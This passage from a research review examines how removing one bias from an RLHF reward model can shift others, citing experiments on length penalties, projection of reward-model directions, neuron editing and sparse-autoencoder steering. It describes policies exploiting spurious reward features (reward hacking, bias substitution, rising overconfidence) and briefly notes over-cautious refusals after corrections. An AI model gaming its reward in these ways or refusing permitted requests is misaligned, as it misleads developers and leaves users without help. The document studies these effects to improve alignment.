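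A quick best-of-n test can wrongly predict whether removing one bias will raise or lower another in later training with a fixed β. For example, if two biases correlate at 0.3, removing the first raises the second from 1.21 to 1.25 under best-of-16, but lowers it from 0.325 to 0.25 under reinforcement learning with β = 4 and no rescaling.

Lamparth and colleagues propose separating the two effects by multiplying the corrected reward by a constant that restores its original spread on the audit set. If the audit answers come from the starting policy, this also restores the original KL divergence. The constant is usually, but not always, above 1. For example, with a = 0.5, b = w = 1 and correlations of −0.6 and −0.4 between the first bias and the other two features, subtracting that bias increases the variance of the reward from 1.25 to 2. The policy then moves further from its starting point.

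### Names for the outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify the removal of a bias by whether the optimised policy's average true reward rises or falls, and whether its average for any other spurious feature changes.

| True reward | Other spurious features unchanged | At least one shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful removal | Contaminated success |
| Unchanged | No effect | Neutral bias substitution |
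| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

All six outcomes occur in the linear-Gaussian model at fixed β, where the correlation ρ determines the column and σ13 determines the row. If longer answers from the starting policy tend to be better (σ13 = 0.3) and length is unrelated to the second bias, removing the reward for length lowers average quality from 0.325 to 0.25. This is overcorrection even though length itself does not improve answers. Overcorrection can also occur when the correction is too large or removes the useful part of a partly informative feature.

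The name "substitution" is slightly misleading, because a shift in either direction counts. Lamparth and colleagues checked their classification in simulations, and the policy's use of the second bias fell by about 0.16 in both the neutral and the harmful case that they present as typical substitution. In the harmful case, quality fell along with both biases.

In this model the second bias can't have caused the loss, although the name also suggests that it did, because the change in true reward depends on σ13 and not on ρ. Removing the first bias affects the second bias and quality separately. A study that finds substitution should therefore report which way each feature moved, and it needs further evidence to attribute the loss to one of them.

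How a removal is classified can also depend on what the developer holds constant. The overcorrection above, from 0.325 to 0.25, assumes a fixed β. If the KL divergence is fixed at 1 instead, the same removal raises quality slightly, from 0.97 to 1.00, but also raises the second bias, so it counts as a contaminated success.

In real data no average stays exactly the same, so Lamparth and colleagues treat changes within the range of sampling noise as zero. They deliberately count a shift in any one spurious feature as redirection, without correcting for the number of features, which makes the test more sensitive but produces more false alarms. With ten unrelated features, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be about 40%. The classification can also miss redirection, because it ignores shifts in features that are partly informative. For example, it might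 miss a policy that replaced flattery with padding if length counted as relevant to quality.

### What the model leaves out

Lamparth and colleagues built the model to show that each outcome is possible, and to help prove that tests on a fixed set of answers cannot tell the outcomes apart. They say they did not intend it as an empirical description of RLHF. The formulas are more useful for predicting the direction of a change than its size.

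The model has no interaction between biases in the reward, but one can be added. Suppose the two biases are uncorrelated, with a = b = 1 and β = 4 as before, and the reward contains an extra term κ × f1 × f2, so that raising both features by one unit gives an interaction of I = κ. If the biases compound, with κ = 1, removing the first bias and the extra term lowers the second from 0.33 to 0.25. If they compete, with κ = −1, the second rises from 0.20 to 0.25. Compounding therefore has a similar effect to a positive correlation, and competition to a negative one. The policy's behaviour alone would not show whether the cause was in the reward model or in the starting policy's answers.

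A curved reward causes a different problem, which Lamparth and colleagues model in a second version by adding a term in the square of the first bias. A mild curve (0.4 × f1², at β = 4) makes every shift a quarter larger without changing its sign. In each of 50 runs per setting, they also fitted reward models to 100,000 simulated comparisons. The average shifts closely matched the formulas, which confirms the algebra but not the model's assumptions.

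With a stronger curve, 1.0 × f1², the result depends on the answers used to estimate the bias. Suppose the first bias is length. If the audit answers have average length, the correction subtracts 1.0 per unit of length, and both the second bias and true reward fall. But if the audit answers are 1.5 standard deviations shorter than average, the reward mostly decreases with length among those answers. The estimated length bias is then −1.4, so the correction adds 1.4 per unit of length. The policy's average length rises by 0.70, the second bias by 0.21 and true reward by 0.14. This counts as a contaminated success because the classification doesn't depend on whether the policy's use of the targeted bias went down.

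The linear model also cannot reproduce a common pattern in RLHF. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) describes earlier findings that true reward first rises and then falls as optimisation continues. In the linear-Gaussian model, average true reward is proportional to 1/β, so weakening the penalty can only raise it steadily or lower it steadily. Real features also have limits. Confidence cannot rise indefinitely, and a policy that already puts every answer in bullet points cannot use them more often.

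Finally, the model takes the features as given. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that earlier theory on how optimisation changes the distribution of answers typically assumed linear rewards over fixed, known features. A neural reward model learns its own features from the training answers, and an optimised policy may write answers unlike any of those. The reward model's weights on length and formatting, and the correlation between these two features, could then differ from those measured before the policy was trained.

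## What happened in experiments that removed one bias?

Lamparth and colleagues penalised length while training a policy, then measured its accuracy, confidence and sycophancy. This is probably the fullest test of a single correction, since most other studies of length corrections report little beyond length and a quality score.

### A length penalty in reinforcement learning

They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on prompts from UltraFeedback, with Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model. The policy's reward for an answer was

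reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100).

The length penalty λ was 0, 4 or 8, with four random seeds for each value. At λ = 8, the penalty subtracted 8 units of reward for every 100 tokens. In the automated search for biases described earlier, false but plausible details raised this reward model's score by 2.52 units. At λ = 8, such details would increase the total reward only if they took fewer than about 31 tokens.

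The policy was trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt (four here) and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Standard GRPO also divides each score's difference from the average by the spread of the group's scores, which makes it more like training with a fixed KL budget than with a fixed β.

After 600 training steps, the researchers tested each policy on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and 1,000 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA, which offers no answer options. On TriviaQA, the policy gave a guess and its stated confidence, which is the probability it assigned to the guess being right. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, checked the guesses against the reference answers. To measure sycophancy, the researchers challenged the policy's answers and counted how often it abandoned a correct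 one.

In the table, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen correct guess has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 if confidence carries no information about whether a guess is correct, and 1 if every correct guess has a higher confidence than every wrong one. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across ten bands of confidence. Brackets show 95% intervals.

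| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 (0.78–0.82) | 0.82 (0.80–0.83) | 0.84 (0.82–0.85) |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.72 (0.71–0.74) | 0.71 (0.67–0.74) | 0.65 (0.62–0.69) |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 (0.23–0.28) | 0.30 (0.26–0.34) | 0.41 (0.32–0.50) |
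| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 (0.53–0.58) | 0.52 (0.47–0.57) | 0.41 (0.29–0.52) |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 (0.59–0.62) | 0.61 (0.59–0.63) | 0.62 (0.60–0.63) |
| Correct answers abandoned | 0.65 | 0.58 (0.52–0.64) | 0.65 (0.59–0.70) | 0.60 (0.54–0.66) |

Training without a penalty did not change confidence or accuracy, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause the later changes. MMLU accuracy and sycophancy did not change reliably at any penalty. The sycophancy result is only weak evidence of no effect, because the intervals are about 12 points wide and the model already abandoned most of its correct answers before training. It also covers only one kind of sycophancy, so a length penalty could still have changed how often the policy praises users.

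Lamparth and colleagues classify the result at λ = 8 as harmful bias substitution because confidence rose and accuracy fell. However, that penalty went beyond removing the length bias and pushed the policy to be brief. Unpenalised training had lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, and λ = 4 was enough to undo that. At λ = 8, answers were 22 tokens shorter than before training. The harm is clear only at λ = 8. At λ = 4, the intervals for confidence and TriviaQA accuracy overlap with those at λ = 0. A milder correction may be harmless or, as the researchers suggest, four seeds may be too few to detect the harm.

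The policy also became more overconfident, mostly because it was wrong more often. The gap between its average confidence and its accuracy grew by 0.19, from 0.24 to 0.43, and the fall in accuracy accounts for 0.15 of that increase. Reporting higher confidence in an answer can't make the answer wrong, so the rise in confidence doesn't explain the fall in accuracy.

The proposed link through hedging, which adds tokens and lowers this model's reward, is plausible but indirect. The policy learned from ordinary chat prompts, but it states its confidence on TriviaQA as a number, with no hedging words to cut. The researchers did not count hedges in the chat answers. They suggest regressing reward on stated confidence among answers of similar length to the same prompt, which would show whether the reward model favored confidence.

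### Did brevity itself lower accuracy?

Writing less is unlikely to be the direct reason the policy got more questions wrong. A TriviaQA answer in this test needs only a guess and a number, and an MMLU answer is a single letter, so neither can get much shorter. The stable MMLU score also suggests that the policy had not lost general knowledge.

A subtler version of this explanation is still possible. A policy trained to be brief might give an incomplete name, skip part of the required format or decline to answer. Any of these could cause a response to be marked wrong on TriviaQA without affecting a single-letter answer on MMLU.

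The fall in AUROC fits this version surprisingly well. Suppose the penalty made 15 of every 56 correct guesses wrong, at random, without changing stated confidence. Accuracy would fall from 0.56 to 0.41. The new errors would have the same spread of confidence as the remaining correct guesses, so the AUROC between those two groups would be 0.5. The overall AUROC would then be (0.44 × 0.72 + 0.15 × 0.5) / 0.59 = 0.66, close to the observed 0.65. The weaker link between confidence and correctness could therefore be a by-product of the extra errors.

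At λ = 8, the calibration error is 0.41 and the gap between average confidence and average accuracy is 0.43. If both figures came from the same answers, the calibration error could not be smaller than the gap, and rounding is too small to explain the difference. Perhaps some answers counted as wrong but had no usable confidence figure.

Lamparth and colleagues did not measure refusals. They think refusals are unlikely to have caused the falls in accuracy and AUROC, because those falls would remain under any rescaling of the confidence figures. That argument rules out a change in how the policy uses the probability scale, but it does not rule out refusals, because a refusal counts as wrong on any scale.

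The experiment shows that a strong length penalty can damage behaviour it doesn't target, but it doesn't yet show that optimisation pressure moved from length to confidence and caused the errors. To help settle this, researchers could tell the unpenalised policy to answer as briefly as possible and see whether its accuracy also falls. They could also read the answers from the worst seed, since the interval of 0.29 to 0.52 implies that the seeds differed a lot.

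### Two length corrections and their side effects

Shinoda and colleagues measured more surface features, as a baseline for their method of editing a reward model's neurons. They had a reward model score five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, then used DPO to train Gemma-2-9b-it on preference pairs made from the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt. They repeated this with two length corrections. One subtracts 0.001 units of reward per character. The other uses a local regression to estimate the typical reward at each length and subtracts that estimate.

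The table gives averages per answer on MT-Bench, a set of test questions. Each bold phrase has two markers, one at either end. The last column shows the number of markers divided by answer length.

| Reward model and correction | Characters | Exclamation marks | Paragraph breaks | Bold markers | Bold markers per 1,000 characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma before DPO | 1,323 | 0.42 | 7.80 | 14.82 | 11.2 |
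| GRM, none | 1,538 | 0.50 | 8.62 | 21.22 | 13.8 |
| GRM, fixed penalty | 1,194 | 0.66 | 7.64 | 18.30 | 15.3 |
| GRM, regression | 1,446 | 0.62 | 8.40 | 19.98 | 13.8 |
| FsfairX, none | 1,612 | 0.24 | 7.85 | 18.64 | 11.6 |
| FsfairX, fixed penalty | 1,346 | 0.24 | 6.65 | 15.25 | 11.3 |
| FsfairX, regression | 1,289 | 0.20 | 6.20 | 14.20 | 11.0 |

With GRM, both corrections increased exclamation marks and reduced bold text and paragraph breaks. With FsfairX, bold text and paragraph breaks also fell, but exclamation marks stayed level or fell. Correcting one bias can therefore increase or reduce other features, and the same correction can affect the same feature differently under two reward models.

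Formatting fell mostly because answers got shorter. Under FsfairX, the number of bold markers per character hardly changed. Under GRM with the fixed penalty, it rose by 11%, even though the number per answer fell.

The increase in the trained policies' use of exclamation marks is harder to explain, because the corrected labels favoured exclamation marks less. Among preference pairs whose answers had different numbers of exclamation marks, uncorrected GRM labelled the answer with more as preferred in 67.6% of cases. The fixed penalty lowered that share to 59.0% and the regression lowered it to 66.3%. One possible reason for the increase is that an exclamation mark adds only one character, so it can still make an answer sound enthusiastic when other ways of doing so are too long.

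Chance could also explain the increase. MT-Bench has 80 questions with two turns each, so an increase of 0.16 per answer is at most about 26 exclamation marks in total, and a few answers with many exclamation marks could account for that. Shinoda and colleagues report no repeated runs or intervals for these counts.

It is also unclear whether the corrections improved the answers. In all four corrected cases, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose by 1 to 6 points, while the ordinary win rate fell by 2 to 7 points. The same correction would count as a contaminated success on the first measure and as harmful bias substitution on the second.

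### Corrections that overshoot

Some corrections reverse the bias they target. This may have happened in the newer reward models, which came to prefer concise answers after developers curated the training data for length. The newer models differ from the older DeBERTa model in many ways besides curation, so comparing them is not a controlled experiment. But a second intervention on the same models supports the view that length was the problem.

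To remove a feature, Fein and colleagues took the average internal state of a reward model on answers with the feature, subtracted the average on answers without it, and deleted the component of every internal state that lies along this difference. When they removed verbosity this way, the four newer models became 2 to 19 points more accurate on verbose correct solutions. The AllenAI model gained the most, rising from 56.2% to 75.5%. Accuracy on concise correct solutions changed by less than a point.

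For DeBERTa, the same procedure lowered accuracy on verbose solutions from 83.7% to 46.6%, which is about chance. Its accuracy on concise solutions was already near chance.

The correction's effect also depends on the setting. It made the AllenAI model fairer to long answers in mathematics, but on the broader mix of tasks in RewardBench 2, it raised the model's correlation between reward and length from 0.37 to 0.44, which suggests a stronger length bias.

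Developers can also balance the training data so that longer answers win no more often than shorter ones. Singhal and colleagues tried this in 2024, and Lamparth and colleagues summarise the results. On WebGPT, a dataset of comparisons between long answers to questions, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance. On two other datasets it fell by 8.1 and 6.9 points. In one of these, RLCD, the reward model kept most of its length bias, as the correlation between reward and length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

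Lamparth and colleagues also report that Bu and colleagues (2025) repeated the balancing on WebGPT and found a smaller loss of 3.2 points. After reinforcement learning, a GPT-4o judge preferred the policy trained with the balanced reward model in 25% of comparisons and the uncorrected policy in 45%. Balancing also more than doubled the reward model's failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer answer. This would be expected if length is partly informative, because balancing obscures when extra length is useful as well as when it is padding.

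A similar loss can occur in DPO. When Park and colleagues (2024) added a length penalty to the training objective, the policy's win rate on summaries of Reddit posts fell from about 0.56 to about 0.45 at β = 0.05. They described the fall as not statistically significant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it was significant. Changes at other values of β were too small to distinguish from noise.

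In several of the harmful cases, the corrected policy produced shorter answers than the model it started from. Answers fell from 192 to 170 tokens under the strong GRPO penalty, and from 198 to 125 under Bu and colleagues' balancing. A correction can also do harm when answers stay at their original length, as happened in an experiment on another length correction.

### ODIN's separate length output

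ODIN, which Chen, Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2024, was an early attempt to separate length from quality inside the reward model. It has two outputs, and their sum is trained to predict people's choices. Training also pushes one output to correlate with length and the other not to. The developer then discards the length output and optimises the policy on the quality output.

In the original ODIN experiments, the quality output had almost no correlation with length, and the resulting policies scored better than ordinary ones at the same answer length. Later attempts to reproduce the method had less favourable results. Lamparth and colleagues report that Bu and colleagues found no advantage over the uncorrected policy: ODIN won 28% of comparisons and lost 31%. That comparison used a fixed training step, and ODIN's answers were shorter, so it doesn't directly contradict the original result.

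Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, rebuilt ODIN on a 3-billion-parameter model and compared it with their own correction. Their correction adds training pairs in which a language model has changed either an answer's length or its content while trying to hold the other constant. The win rates below are against Llama-2-7B-chat on AlpacaEval.

| Policy | Length-controlled win rate | Ordinary win rate | Average length |
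|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 16.97% | 25.71% | 2,061 |
| Uncorrected reward model | 18.97% | 28.45% | 2,048 |
| ODIN | 12.19% | 11.34% | 1,026 |
| Edited training pairs | 37.18% | 32.55% | 1,118 |

ODIN halved the length of the answers and lowered both win rates. The policy from the edited pairs wrote answers nearly as short and had much higher win rates, so making answers much shorter than the starting model's does not always lower win rates.

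We can't conclude much about ODIN in general from these results. It scored below the starting model, which may mean that the reproduction failed. The reward models in the study were also weak, all averaging between 48.6% and 50.6% on the first version of RewardBench, where guessing gives 50%. The study trained only one policy on each reward model, which is weak evidence for ranking the methods.

The original ODIN experiments and the two reproductions don't show whether formatting, confidence or sycophancy changed. Length was the only surface feature Kim and colleagues measured in their policies' answers. Their edits may well have affected other features, because their ways of changing an answer's length included adding filler and changing its format.

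Measuring formatting would have been especially useful for ODIN. As in the earlier linear examples, forcing a reward to be uncorrelated with length can make it penalise length when long answers also tend to have formatting it rewards. ODIN's quality output could then favour short, heavily formatted answers while appearing free of length bias. Bu and colleagues instead kept a length output and let its weight depend on the prompt. Their policy beat the uncorrected one by 37% to 28% and gave somewhat shorter answers, but they did not measure other surface features either.

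### Agreement, hedging and refusals

Removing sycophancy tends to reduce useful agreement along with the harmful kind. Fein and colleagues removed the direction for agreeing with the user from five reward models and tested each on four sets of questions. Agreement with a mistaken user fell in 17 of the 20 combinations. But in 18 of the 20, the model became less likely to accept a correct suggestion on questions it would otherwise get wrong.

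On one set, Skywork-Qwen-8B agreed with mistaken users less often (16.0%, down from 36.5%), but it also accepted correct suggestions less often (16.8%, down from 57.0%). In mathematics, the AllenAI model agreed with mistaken users more often (88.7%, up from 75.6%) and accepted correct suggestions less often (27.6%, down from 96.3%).

Removing a direction can also shrink the whole reward. In one Skywork model, removing the direction for hedging reduced the average gap between preferred and rejected answers on RewardBench 2 from 20.2 units to 5.2, though ranking accuracy changed by only 0.1 points. At a fixed β, shrinking the gap this much would affect a policy like making the KL penalty nearly four times as strong. Other biases might then influence the policy less too, or they might influence it more relative to quality. Fein and colleagues tested each removal only on the bias it targeted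 and on general accuracy, so their results don't show which happens.

Lamparth and colleagues describe two further experiments in which refusals appear. Miao and colleagues (2025) trained three policies with a fixed length penalty and found that quality still declined late in training, and that over-cautious refusals were the remaining problem. They showed this through examples and did not compare the refusal rate with that of an unpenalised policy.

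The other is the reweighting experiment in *Patterning in Practice*, where accuracy on harmless safety prompts fell by 44 points when style favoured the correct answer. Most of the loss came from giving less weight to comparisons that had taught the model to prefer a long, helpful answer to a short refusal. A preference for long answers may be a poor reason to reject a needless refusal, but once it is removed, the reward model has to learn a better one.

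Correcting a bias doesn't always do visible harm. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 studies of methods for reducing biases, and 12 reported better policy answers with no loss in any setting. In one of these, by Zhao and colleagues (2026), the length-controlled win rate rose in all seven settings while the answers became shorter. But only three of the 30 studies reported any surface feature of the policy's answers that could reveal a side effect. All three reported length, and one also reported refusals. In the successful studies, unreported features could therefore have shifted in either direction, or not at all.

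The table includes null results and separates changes in a policy's answers from changes in a reward model's scores.

| Feature removed or reduced | What moved | Direction | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, strong penalty | Stated confidence | Up | Policy, GRPO, four seeds (Lamparth and colleagues) |
| Length, strong penalty | TriviaQA accuracy | Down | Same |
| Length, strong penalty | MMLU accuracy, abandoning correct answers | No reliable change | Same |
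| Length, two corrections | Exclamation marks | Up with GRM, level or down with FsfairX | Policy, DPO, no repeated runs reported (Shinoda and colleagues) |
| Length, two corrections | Bold text and paragraph breaks | Down per answer, level or up per character | Same |
| Length, fixed penalty | Over-cautious refusals | Present, but not compared with an unpenalised policy | Three policies, PPO (Miao and colleagues) |
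| Length, balanced data | Accuracy on human preferences | Down | Reward model (Singhal and colleagues; Bu and colleagues) |
| Style, reweighted data | Preference for needless refusals | Up | Reward model (*Patterning in Practice*) |
| Agreement with the user | Acceptance of correct suggestions | Down in 18 of 20 cases | Five reward models (Fein and colleagues) |

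## Can several named biases be removed together?

Developers can weaken a reward model's preferences for several known features at once, usually with little loss of general accuracy. It is less clear whether the corrections interfere with each other. To find out, researchers need to measure each bias twice, once after correcting it alone and once after correcting all of them together. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for three features, but most other researchers made only one of the two measurements.

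### When the order of corrections matters

The simplest correction estimates how much each feature adds to the score and subtracts that amount. In the earlier example, the reward model has a weight of 1 on length and 0.5 on formatting, and the two features have a correlation of 0.6. Lamparth and colleagues proved that subtracting one jointly fitted term leaves the other coefficients unchanged, so a developer who fits both weights together can subtract the two terms in either order. This holds for any number of features, as long as the reward model and the set of answers stay the same.

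The order of removal matters if the developer fits one feature at a time. A fit on length alone gives a weight of 1.3, because longer answers also have more formatting. Subtracting the length effect at that weight overcorrects for length, and the error carries over into the next fit.

| Procedure | Weight left on length | Weight left on formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Fit both together, subtract in either order | 0 | 0 |
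| Fit and subtract length, then formatting | −0.3 | 0.18 |
| Fit and subtract formatting, then length | 0.36 | −0.6 |

Each further pass through both features shrinks what is left to 36% of its previous size, so repeated passes approach the joint solution.

Combining retraining with subtracting a fitted bias term causes a similar problem. In the earlier example, adding ties that differ only in length and retraining raised the weight on formatting from 0.5 to 0.87. A developer who had fitted the formatting term before retraining would subtract only 0.5 and leave 0.37, while fitting it afterwards would remove the full 0.87.

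Refitting on new answers can also change the coefficients if the features interact in the score. In the earlier competing reward model, length adds 0.86 to the score on average when a fifth of the answers are bold, and 0.37 when nine in ten are. If a developer subtracts 0.86 and the policy then learns to use bold text in nine out of ten answers, the corrected reward model penalises length by 0.49 on average. A developer who refits at this stage would add reward for length. With an additive reward model, the coefficients would be the same on both sets of answers.

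### Projecting out several directions

Fein and colleagues make their correction inside the reward model. They use the same deletion as in their experiment on verbosity. If h is an internal state and p is the direction for the feature, the deletion gives:

new state = h − (p · h) p, where p has length 1.

The deletion happens at the last layer, just before the reward model computes its score. If the score is a weighted sum of the entries in h, the deletion subtracts a fixed multiple of p · h from the reward. It is therefore another way of subtracting a bias term, except that the feature is measured from the model's own internal state.

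Directions can overlap, just as features can correlate. If the directions for length and hedging have a cosine of 0.6, deleting the length direction and then the hedging direction can put back a length component of up to 0.48 times the size of the original state. Fein and colleagues avoid this by first using the Gram-Schmidt procedure to remove from each direction whatever it shares with the earlier ones. The order then doesn't matter, as long as the developer deletes every direction completely or all of them by the same fraction.

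Deleting the hedging direction alone worked well. Before the deletion, a hedge in front of the correct answer lowered accuracy by 9 to 31 points, depending on the reward model. Afterwards, it changed accuracy by less than 4 points in all five models. Position bias was harder to remove. The spread in accuracy across positions on mathematics questions fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points for DeBERTa, but only from 17.2 to 16.0 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, and did not fall at all for Skywork-Llama-8B.

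Fein and colleagues also deleted the directions for length, position, hedging and stated confidence together. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by between 0 and 1.9 points, within the 5-point loss they set as acceptable.

Their figures for the size of the reward give a rare view of how removals combine. The table shows the average gap between preferred and rejected answers on RewardBench 2, and how much each deletion changed it. (It leaves out DeBERTa, whose gap was close to zero, and the deletion for stated confidence.)

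| Reward model | Gap before | Position | Hedging | Length | Sum of the three | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork model with the largest gap | 20.22 | −8.36 | −14.99 | −0.38 | −23.73 | −15.22 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 10.68 | −3.74 | −3.04 | −0.61 | −7.39 | −5.16 |
| Skywork model with the smallest gap | 3.65 | −0.13 | −0.62 | −0.13 | −0.88 | −0.70 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 2.81 | −0.05 | +0.14 | −0.32 | −0.23 | −0.27 |

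In the first two models, removing both directions together has an effect about a third smaller than the sum of their separate effects. If the score is a weighted sum, the effects of removing perpendicular directions would add exactly, so the directions for position and hedging probably overlap in these models. In the other two models, the differences are too small to interpret.

The gap measures how strongly the model separates good answers from bad ones, not how biased it is. Fein and colleagues did not repeat their bias tests after the joint deletion, so we don't know whether the hedging penalty, for example, stayed near zero.

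### Which biases a single direction captures

Fein and colleagues class length, hedging and position as low-complexity biases, which a linear direction largely captures. They class sycophancy and sensitivity to model style as high-complexity biases, which are entangled with the signals the reward model needs.

As another check on this division, they trained a linear classifier to detect each feature from the model's internal states, deleted the direction it used, and trained a new classifier on what remained. For length in the AllenAI model, the classifier's AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.509, where 0.5 is chance, so one direction held almost everything a linear classifier could use. In the small Skywork-Qwen-0.6B model, it fell only from 1.000 to 0.770, so deleting one direction would leave much of the length information in place.

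For sycophancy, the classifier had to distinguish agreement with a user who was wrong from agreement with a user who was right. It initially scored between 0.491 and 0.771. The agreement direction represents agreement itself, and the internal states contain little linear information about whether the user is right. This helps explain why deleting the direction usually also made the models less likely to accept correct suggestions.

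The case for putting model style in the same group is weaker. Classifiers detected style with scores of 0.659 to 0.850, which fell to between 0.534 and 0.621 after one deletion. Position scored similarly in some models. In Skywork-Llama-8B, for example, it fell from 0.642 to 0.516. The boundary between the groups is therefore not very sharp.

For partly informative features, the strength of the correction also matters. Fein and colleagues appended "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to the correct answer to each question. They then measured the correlation between the level that a reward model favoured and whether it had ranked the correct answer highest. Fully deleting the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.182 to 0.386 in Skywork-Qwen-8B. In the AllenAI model, the correlation started at 0.271, fell to 0.102 with full deletion, and rose to 0.332 when only half of the component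 was deleted. If a developer deletes half of one direction and all of another, the order of deletion matters again, even after Gram-Schmidt.

### Editing neurons for five features

Shinoda and colleagues designed their method, CIRM, for several biases from the start. It covers length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text, and overlap, which is the share of an answer's words that also appear in the prompt. It works as follows:

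1. Run the reward model on 500 comparisons from the first version of RewardBench, and record the activation of every neuron after the last token of each answer.
2. For each feature, rank the neurons by the correlation between their activation and the amount of the feature. Select the k neurons with the highest correlations and the k with the lowest.
3. When scoring new answers, replace the activation of each selected neuron with its median over the 500 comparisons.

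The selected neurons then have the same values for both answers in a comparison, so they can't contribute directly to the difference in reward. Other neurons may still carry information about the same features. Some of the selected neurons may also respond to real quality, because the selection depends only on correlation.

Shinoda and colleagues tuned k jointly for all five features, allowing a different value for each. With seven options per feature, an automatic search tried 100 of the 16,807 possible combinations. For each feature, the table shows the number of neurons the search selected and the share of training labels that favoured the answer with more of that feature, before and after the edit.

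| Feature | Neurons, GRM | Labels favouring it, GRM | Neurons, FsfairX | Labels favouring it, FsfairX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 10,000 | 54.9% → 51.7% | 1,000 | 63.2% → 63.4% |
| Paragraph breaks | 10,000 | 55.9% → 52.1% | 200 | 57.4% → 57.8% |
| Overlap with the prompt | 1,000 | 55.5% → 56.0% | 200 | 54.6% → 54.2% |
| Exclamation marks | 400 | 67.6% → 61.9% | 100 | 52.0% → 53.0% |
| Bold text | 100 | 65.3% → 65.0% | 400 | 67.1% → 68.3% |

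In GRM, the edit clearly reduced three of the five preferences. The preference for exclamation marks fell most, although only 400 neurons were selected for it. The 20,000 neurons selected for length and paragraph breaks may have contributed, but the results don't separate their effect from that of the 400. In FsfairX, four of the five preferences rose slightly. Shinoda and colleagues attribute this to the much smaller number of edited neurons, at most 0.085% of the total, compared with 1.7% in GRM.

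### The loss on paragraph breaks

On RewardBench, Shinoda and colleagues looked separately at comparisons in which the better answer had less of a feature. A bias towards that feature does harm in these comparisons, so they expected the edit to raise accuracy. For paragraph breaks, accuracy instead fell from 90.68% to 89.61% for GRM and from 75.63% to 74.91% for FsfairX. They suggest that the drop may come from "an interplay between the intervention for different biases" and leave the question for future work.

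The suggestion is plausible, because longer answers usually have more paragraphs and many of the same neurons could track both. But the loss is tiny. The reported percentages fit a set of 279 comparisons, which would mean GRM got three fewer right and FsfairX two fewer. The gains elsewhere are about as small. On comparisons where the shorter answer was better, FsfairX improved from 77.93% to 78.02%, which is probably a difference of one comparison. To test whether the biases interact, researchers could edit only the neurons for paragraph breaks and see whether the loss disappears, preferably on a much larger set.

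The five-feature edit also improved FsfairX less than correcting for length alone did. The model's overall RewardBench accuracy rose from 86.68% to 86.80% with the edit, but to 89.67% with the fixed length penalty. Unlike the edit, the penalty lowered accuracy where the longer answer was better, from 95.14% to 93.45%. On RM-Bench, both GRM and FsfairX were more accurate when style favoured the correct answer than when it favoured the incorrect one. The edit narrowed this gap from 41.0 to 38.6 points for GRM but widened it from 38.6 to 39.9 for FsfairX.

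### Leaving out one feature at a time

Shinoda and colleagues also trained policies on the edited models' labels. Both the ordinary and length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates rose in three of four combinations of policy and reward model. For one combination, Llama-3-8B-Instruct with FsfairX, they repeated the training, leaving each feature out of the edit in turn.

| Features in the edit | Length-controlled win rate | Ordinary win rate | MT-Bench score |
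|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.78% | 49.74% | 7.64 |
| All five | 39.49% | 51.19% | 7.62 |
| All but length | 37.10% | 49.83% | 7.81 |
| All but paragraph breaks | 38.20% | 50.89% | 7.53 |
| All but overlap | 40.02% | 50.24% | 7.54 |
| All but exclamation marks | 37.06% | 50.21% | 7.56 |
| All but bold text | 38.38% | 50.06% | 7.29 |

The full edit is best or second best on each measure except MT-Bench, where it ranks third, counting the unedited model. Leaving paragraph breaks out of the edit lowered all three scores, so including them seems to help the policy even though accuracy fell on the paragraph comparisons.

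The table also allows a rough test of additivity. Editing all five features together raises the length-controlled win rate by 1.71 points. If each edit contributed a fixed amount, the losses from leaving each one out would also add up to 1.71, but they add up to 6.69. Taken at face value, this means the edits work much better together than apart.

Chance is a more likely explanation. All five losses are calculated from the full edit's score, so a lucky result there would inflate all of them. If that score were 1.2 points too high, the losses and the gain would match. AlpacaEval has 805 questions, so the standard error of a win rate near 50% can be as large as 1.8 points. Less biased labels are also an unlikely explanation for the policy's improvement, since FsfairX's labels were about as biased after the edit as before.

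### Switching off sparse features

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's internal state as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used ready-made sparse autoencoders to look for features that respond to Markdown.

The method uses 500 generated pairs of answers with the same words, one with Markdown and one without, and measures how much more active each feature is on the Markdown version. It ranks the features by the average difference divided by its variance, which favours features that respond both strongly and consistently. While the reward model scores an answer, the method sets the top ten features to zero, converts the result back into an internal state, and lets the computation continue.

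Across six reward models built on Llama 3.1, average accuracy on RM-Bench rose by 7.3 points when the incorrect answer had more style. It fell by 5.1 points when the correct answer had more style, and by 1.0 when the styles matched. For the older Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the accuracy gap between the first two kinds of comparison narrowed from 41.6 to 27.4 points. Much of the remaining gap may be due to length, which also varies in RM-Bench and was not targeted by the ten features.

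The same procedure worked on politeness. Sun and colleagues added phrases such as "glad to help" to the incorrect answers in 200 comparisons, which lowered the Skywork model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%. Switching off politeness features raised it to 66.0%. However, they did not switch off the Markdown and politeness features together.

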